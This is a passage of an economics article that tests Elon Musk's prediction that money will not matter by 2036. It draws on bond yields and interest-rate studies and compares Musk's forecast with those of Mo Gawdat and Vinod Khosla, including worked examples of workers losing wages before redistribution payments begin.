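A yield of 2.95 percent is therefore strong evidence that investors don't consider Musk's prediction likely. It is much weaker evidence that they have dismissed it, because a 10 percent chance of it coming true would add only about one percentage point to the yield.

Yields have risen by almost that much. The ten-year real rate rose from 2.06 percent in July 2025 to 2.36 percent a year later, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026). If a growing belief in a tenfold economy explained the whole rise, investors would have raised their estimate of its probability from zero to about 10 percent.

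An expected AI productivity boom probably doesn't explain the whole rise in bond yields. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reported that a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank thought this might be part of the reason. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, found that investors mostly blamed heavy borrowing. Large technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, and the US government was running a deficit of about 6 percent of GDP.

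Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, thinks government deficits matter most. If the AI boom had been holding up long-term yields, he would have expected them to fall when AI shares fell sharply after the November elections, but they did not. That test covers only one week, though, and real yields rose again soon afterward.

Bond investors also don't seem to expect the falling prices that Musk forecasts. On December 3, ordinary ten-year Treasury bonds yielded 5.08 percent, about 2.1 points more than inflation-protected ones. That gap is roughly the inflation rate that investors expect.

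### Studies of the interest-rate test

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using real interest rates to forecast advanced AI. It considers two scenarios, one in which AI makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year and one in which AI kills everyone. Either would give people less reason to save, so real interest rates should rise if investors expect one or the other. High rates would therefore not necessarily show that investors expect the abundance Musk predicts.

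Chow and colleagues found that in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth. Inflation forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. None of these economies was growing at close to 26 percent a year, so applying the relationship to Musk's prediction is a large extrapolation. In an earlier online post, they argued that low 30- to 50-year real rates meant either that transformative AI was decades away or that markets were badly underestimating it. The American 30-year real rate has since reached about 3 percent, according to Robertson, close to its highest level in 18 years.

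*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how bond yields responded to new information, using 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if faster AI progress meant faster growth for everyone. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

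In a standard model, this means that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, seem slightly less likely. Good news about AI wouldn't naturally have either effect. Andrews and Farboodi can't determine which explanation is right, but their result shows that investors take AI seriously enough to move government bond prices.

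### Why interest rates could miss the signal

One possible explanation is that investors expect the gains to go to a small number of people. In the Ramsey rule, the interest rate depends on how fast bond buyers expect their own consumption to grow. A nurse who fears that a robot will take her job may expect her consumption to fall by 2 percent a year. With the same *ρ* and *θ* as before, she would accept a real interest rate of −1 percent to have something to live on later. If many savers are in her position, rates can fall even while the economy booms.

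The economist Caleb Maresca has produced models with opposite results for interest rates. In Maresca (2025), households race to own capital before AI takes over work, which pushes rates up well before the technology arrives. In a later paper, summarized by Blockworks, the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2 percent to 11 percent. Low interest rates are therefore compatible with very fast growth if ownership of capital is concentrated enough, but most people would still have to worry about money.

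Growth may also change what money can buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. More of the same goods would make an extra dollar less valuable, but a new treatment that added 20 healthy years to someone's life might make saving for 2036 very attractive. Interest rates would then rise by less than the formula predicts.

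Markets may also be wrong, and people who believe Musk can't easily correct them. An investor can bet on higher interest rates, but the winnings will be worthless if money becomes worthless in 2036. It makes more sense to spend more now, but a few thousand people doing that will hardly affect a bond market worth trillions of dollars.

Some investors may express their optimism by buying shares instead. Share prices are even harder to interpret, as Chow and colleagues point out, because faster growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate that investors use to value them. If profits grow as fast as the economy, the price of all shares, as a multiple of this year's profits, is

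1 / (*r* − *g*) = 1 / (*ρ* + (*θ* − 1)*g*)

When *θ* is 1, growth drops out of the formula, and the multiple is the same whether investors expect 2 percent growth or 23 percent. When *θ* is 2, the same rise in expected growth cuts the multiple from 33 to about 4, so belief in Musk's prediction would make the whole market much cheaper. Shares in AI companies could still rise sharply if investors expected those companies to take a growing share of all profits. High prices for AI shares are therefore compatible with ordinary expectations for the economy.

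Companies' spending may be more informative. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 paper by Wachter and Wachter, which concludes that American technology companies' huge investments, together with industry forecasts, imply high expected GDP growth, but with a lot of uncertainty. However, the companies might spend almost as much if each mainly feared losing its customers to the others.

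## How Mo Gawdat's and Vinod Khosla's forecasts compare with Musk's

Bond investors seem to doubt that abundance will arrive by 2036. Two other technologists, Mo Gawdat and Vinod Khosla, expect abundance, but only after a decade or more of serious trouble. Both expect that trouble to be ongoing in 2036, when Musk thinks money will stop mattering.

### Gawdat's 12 to 15 bad years

Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google's long-shot projects laboratory, Google X, told Steven Bartlett on the podcast The Diary of a CEO on August 4, 2025, that a "short-term dystopia" was now unavoidable. He counted its length "exactly as 12 to 15 years" (transcript, The Singju Post, 2025). He expected growing signs of it in 2026 and a "clear slip" in 2027. Counted from 2027, it would end between 2039 and 2042.

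Gawdat blames this on people rather than machines. He thinks people will use AI for war and surveillance, and that whoever owns the best AI will take most of the money and power. Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* summed up the cause as human "stupidity". Gawdat told a conference of the South African financial company PSG that the disruption could exceed that of the Great Depression or the Second World War, according to Moonstone's *Why AI could change everything we value about work and wealth*. This is an extreme comparison, since the war killed more than 60 million people, and Moonstone reports no figures to support it.

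Gawdat called the idea that AI will create enough new jobs "100% crap", though he added that he was not sure about anything. He cited his own relationship start-up, Emma.love, which he said would once have needed 350 developers but now had only himself, another engineer and a lot of AIs. Bartlett objected that people found more uses for coal when it became cheaper, and that the same could happen with software. Gawdat's example can't settle whether it will, because it is only one small company.

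When Bartlett offered his girlfriend's breathwork retreats as a business that machines would not take over, Gawdat asked who her customers were. They were probably accountants and other people with salaries, so she would lose her customers if AI replaced the accountants.

According to the episode's description on Poddtoppen, a podcast directory, "all jobs will be gone by 2037". That goes further than Gawdat's remark to Bartlett that the best people at any job would stay "for a while".

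He also expects capitalism to lose its basis, which he calls labor arbitrage. By this he means paying a worker one dollar and selling the product for two, according to Fanatical Futurist (2026). He told Bartlett that materials and machines are no exception, because other workers mined and built them. This is close to Marx's account of profit, and its weakness is that a landlord or patent owner can earn a great deal while employing almost nobody. Private ownership and profit might survive even if robots replaced all workers, because the robots' owners could still charge for what the robots made, as long as somebody had money to pay.

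Gawdat expects "the ultimate utopia of abundance" to follow the bad years. He told Info-Tech Research Group that the costs of energy and production would fall toward zero, but that capitalism does not work by giving everyone everything. At the PSG conference he questioned whether money would keep its present meaning. He gave no date for the end of money.

Gawdat thinks the bad years will end when people hand over the important decisions to AI. He expects competition to force this, because a company that let a better AI decide would beat one that did not. That is plausible, but it explains only how AI might come to run companies, which could still use it to make profits for their owners. He expects a kinder outcome because he thinks advanced intelligence avoids war and waste, which use energy inefficiently. But efficiency doesn't determine a system's goals, and an army can use fuel efficiently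 while fighting a war.

Fortune (2025) presented Gawdat as an opponent of the technology leaders who promise a "golden era", because he thinks AI will destroy jobs. His view on jobs is close to what Musk told The Economist, although Musk argued at the White House in September 2026 that AI would raise demand for human labor (Hilotin, 2026, in *Elon Musk*). Both men also ultimately rely on AI being benevolent. They differ mainly over the transition, which Musk calls "a bumpy road" and Gawdat compares to a world war.

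### Khosla's condition

Khosla cofounded the computer company Sun Microsystems and now runs the investment firm Khosla Ventures. Within four days of the interview's publication, he wrote on X that he would "modify" Musk's prediction to say that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg took this as a warning that producing abundance and sharing it are separate problems.

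Khosla linked to his September 2024 essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, in which he argues that earlier inventions such as the microprocessor were tools for the human brain, but AI multiplies the brain itself, so new jobs may not replace old ones as they usually have. Without strong policy, a small elite could thrive while everyone else faced economic instability. He thinks democracies can prevent this by redistributing income, perhaps through a universal basic income, because "capitalism is by permission of democracy".

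The best-known estimate in Khosla's essay is that AI could do 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs (Royle 2024, *Silicon Valley billionaire Vinod Khosla says AI will handle 80% of work*). Multiplying the two figures gives 64 percent. Khosla often describes this as two thirds of all *jobs*, but it is closer to two thirds of the *work*. If AI takes over 80 percent of what five accountants do, their firm can keep all five for one day a week, or keep one full time and dismiss four. Khosla's essay imagines a one-day workweek, but most firms would probably find it cheaper to dismiss people.

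Khosla's timetable in 2024 was much slower than Musk's. He imagined a million humanoid robots in ten years and a billion in 25, whereas Musk now expects more than a billion by 2036. Khosla also thought growth might reach 5 percent a year, and at that rate an economy takes 47 years to grow tenfold. He expected a messy transition, apparently 10 to 25 years later, from 2034 to 2049.

He has since moved his dates forward. At an investors' conference at Stanford in 2025, he said that AI could do most of the work in most jobs "well before 2030", according to *Khosla warns of disrupted decade before AI boom brings abundance*. Companies would do well for about five years. The decade from 2030 to 2040 would bring large layoffs, and by 2035 a "hugely deflationary economy". After 2040 there could be plenty for nearly everyone, if countries agreed to redistribute wealth. (Lichtenberg attributes the phrase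 "deflationary decade" to Khosla, but it comes from the conference report's summary.)

Khosla's reply to Musk is odd if taken literally, because Khosla himself forecasts no abundance in 2036, even with good politics. He was more likely using Musk's prediction to draw attention to his own argument.

Khosla's price forecasts have also become more dramatic. In December 2023 he expected AI to be "hugely deflationary over twenty five years", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts AI will deflate the economy* (2023). Entrepreneur India's *Vinod Khosla’s AI Vision* quotes him predicting that $10,000 could buy in 2050 what $50,000 buys today, which requires prices to fall by roughly 6 percent a year. *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he said in March 2026 that by 2040, $10,000 could buy more than a $100,000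 income does now, including housing, food and health care. Prices would have to fall by about 15 percent a year, starting now, for that to happen.

That is almost the same rate as Musk's tenfold growth would produce if money grew at its usual pace. But it doesn't fit the 5 percent growth in Khosla's essay. If output grows by 5 percent a year while prices fall by 15 percent, total spending in dollars shrinks by about 11 percent a year, nearly as fast as between 1929 and 1933. Unless Khosla now expects much faster growth, the falling prices he predicts would be very hard on anyone with a mortgage.

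### The three forecasts side by side

| | Musk | Gawdat | Khosla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI will do, and when | Nearly every job within about ten years, office work first | Nearly every job, with robots able to replace human strength by 2028 to 2030 | 80% of the work in 80% of jobs by about 2030 |
| Jobs on the way | "A bumpy road", then work is optional | Trouble from 2027; the best workers last longest | A good few years, then layoffs from 2030 to 2040 |
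| Prices on the way | General deflation, perhaps from 2028 | Production costs tend to zero, with no date | "Hugely deflationary" by 2035 |
| Who must act | The Treasury, then a benevolent AI | People, by teaching AI good values, then the AI | Elected governments, by redistributing wealth |
| Money | Irrelevant by 2036 | May lose its present meaning | Still in use in 2040, but buys ten times as much |
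| When life is good for most people | 2036 | 2039 to 2042 | After 2040 |
| What he stands to gain | Shares in Tesla and SpaceX | Emma.love, books and speeches | An early stake in OpenAI and other AI investments |

### Losing wages before payments begin

Musk, Gawdat and Khosla all expect machines to produce abundance eventually. Their practical disagreement is about how people will live between losing their wages and receiving a share of that abundance, and none of them has given a date for the first payment.

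Suppose a worker's pay falls from $50,000 to $25,000 a year in January 2030, because AI has taken over most of her job, and government payments begin in January 2035. She has $10,000 in savings. After cutting back, her household needs $40,000 a year, including $16,000 for a fixed mortgage. The table leaves out interest and compares two cases, one where prices stay the same and one where everything except the mortgage gets 15 percent cheaper each year.

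| Year | Shortfall, steady prices | Savings or debt at year's end | Shortfall, falling prices | Savings or debt at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $15,000 | −$5,000 | $15,000 | −$5,000 |
| 2031 | $15,000 | −$20,000 | $11,400 | −$16,400 |
| 2032 | $15,000 | −$35,000 | $8,300 | −$24,700 |
| 2033 | $15,000 | −$50,000 | $5,700 | −$30,500 |
| 2034 | $15,000 | −$65,000 | $3,500 | −$34,000 |

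Her savings run out after eight months, more than four years before the first payment. Falling prices help her considerably, but only if her remaining pay holds up. If her pay also falls by 15 percent a year, she ends 2034 with a debt of $66,000, slightly more than if prices had held steady, and each dollar she owes is worth almost twice as much as in 2030. Few banks would lend to her for that long, so she would probably lose the house, and a generous payment in 2035 would not get it back.

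Khosla's figures have a similar gap. He told Fortune that $15 trillion of American GDP is labor and will "mostly go away". In June 2026 he wrote in the Financial Times that his tax plan could raise nearly $1 trillion a year by the late 2030s if AI disruption is high (reposted by Kritik Bakis as *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates*). That is about $2,900 a year per American. If prices have fallen by 90 percent, a family of four could live well on its share. But layoffs would start around 2030, when $2,900 would still buy about what it buys today.

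The best-known part of Khosla's plan would not help people with no income, who need help most. From 2030, Americans earning less than $100,000 would pay no income tax, and higher taxes on capital gains would replace the lost revenue. A nurse who still has her job would benefit, but people with no income already pay no income tax. Khosla has suggested other measures for them, including a basic income and a national pool holding 10 percent of every public company. He proposed the pool in October 2025, according to The American Bazaar (2025).

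When Khosla presented the tax plan in March 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell was doubtful, saying that Congress is "a little better at the near term" (Fortune, 2026). That is a serious problem for any plan that must be in place before people lose their jobs. But filling the early gap would not be especially expensive. Covering the same $15,000 shortfall for one in ten American workers would cost $240 billion a year, or 0.8 percent of output. Khosla is therefore right that politics matters more than technology here, at least until the losses become much larger.

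A government could instead slow automation until payments were ready. Khosla opposes this, warning that countries that resist AI will fall far behind. He cites German labor rules that keep robots from working in shops on Sundays. His condition that politics must "permit" abundance therefore requires governments both to let companies automate and to make them share the gains. A law that delayed the robots might help a shop assistant in 2031 more than a promise of redistribution after 2040.

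Khosla's essay gives a good reason to worry about how fast AI could change work. He compares AI with the decline of farming, which he says employed most Americans in 1900 (the true share was about 40 percent) and 4 percent by 1970. That decline took three generations, so many families left farming when the children chose other work. If AI causes a similar shift in ten years, it will mostly affect people who are halfway through a career.

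If abundance arrives in 2036, on Musk's faster timetable, fewer people will spend years waiting for it, and a rapidly growing economy can afford larger payments. But legislators would have less time to write the rules. Gawdat is less confident that payments would solve the problem. He told Bartlett that people who live on a basic income can't ask the government for a bit more to pay for a breathwork class, and he worries that they would lose freedom by depending on it.

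### Whether three forecasts are better than one

Agreement among Musk, Gawdat and Khosla would be stronger evidence if each had studied the question separately. Suppose someone gives eventual abundance a 10 percent chance and thinks each man is twice as likely to predict it if it is coming as if it isn't. Three independent forecasts would raise the odds from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47 percent, but three forecasts based on the same evidence would count as one and raise the probability only to 18 percent.

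The true figure in this example is probably nearer to 18 percent. Musk, Gawdat and Khosla have all watched the same AI systems improve, and all assume that the improvement will continue until machines can do nearly any job. They also doubt that new jobs will replace the old ones, so an error on that point would affect all three forecasts. The trading firm Citadel Securities argued the opposite in early 2026, in response to a gloomy essay about AI. It pointed out that demand for software engineers had risen by 11 percent in a year and that productivity gains have usually raised incomes.

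They also speak to overlapping audiences. Musk and Khosla both predicted abundance on Nikhil Kamath's podcast, and Khosla's July post was a direct reply to Musk. Khosla had already written in 2014 that AI would bring abundance and greater inequality, so he wasn't simply copying Musk. OpenAI's policy paper follows Khosla's reasoning "almost beat for beat" (Fortune, 2026), but it may not be independent support, because Khosla's firm was OpenAI's first institutional investor, putting in $50 million when the company was worth $1 billion, and Musk helped found it.

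Financial interests make agreement among forecasters less surprising, though they don make a forecast false. People who expect AI to transform the economy tend to invest in it, which then gives them a reason to persuade others. Doubters can have financial interests too. Michael Saylor, who founded the bitcoin-holding company Strategy, "isn't quite buying" Musk's prediction, according to Fore (2026), and his bitcoin would be worthless if money stopped mattering.

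Khosla's warning about the 2030s deserves somewhat more weight than his promise of what comes after. As an investor in OpenAI, he gains little by telling the public that AI could lead to "chaos in society", and he risks encouraging the regulation he opposes. It is less clear that Gawdat gains little from his warnings, since his book *Alive*, scheduled for October 2026, is in his words a "survival guide" to the age of AI. He was right, though, when he guaranteed in August 2025 that somebody like Musk would become a trillionaire before 2030. Musk became one ten months later.
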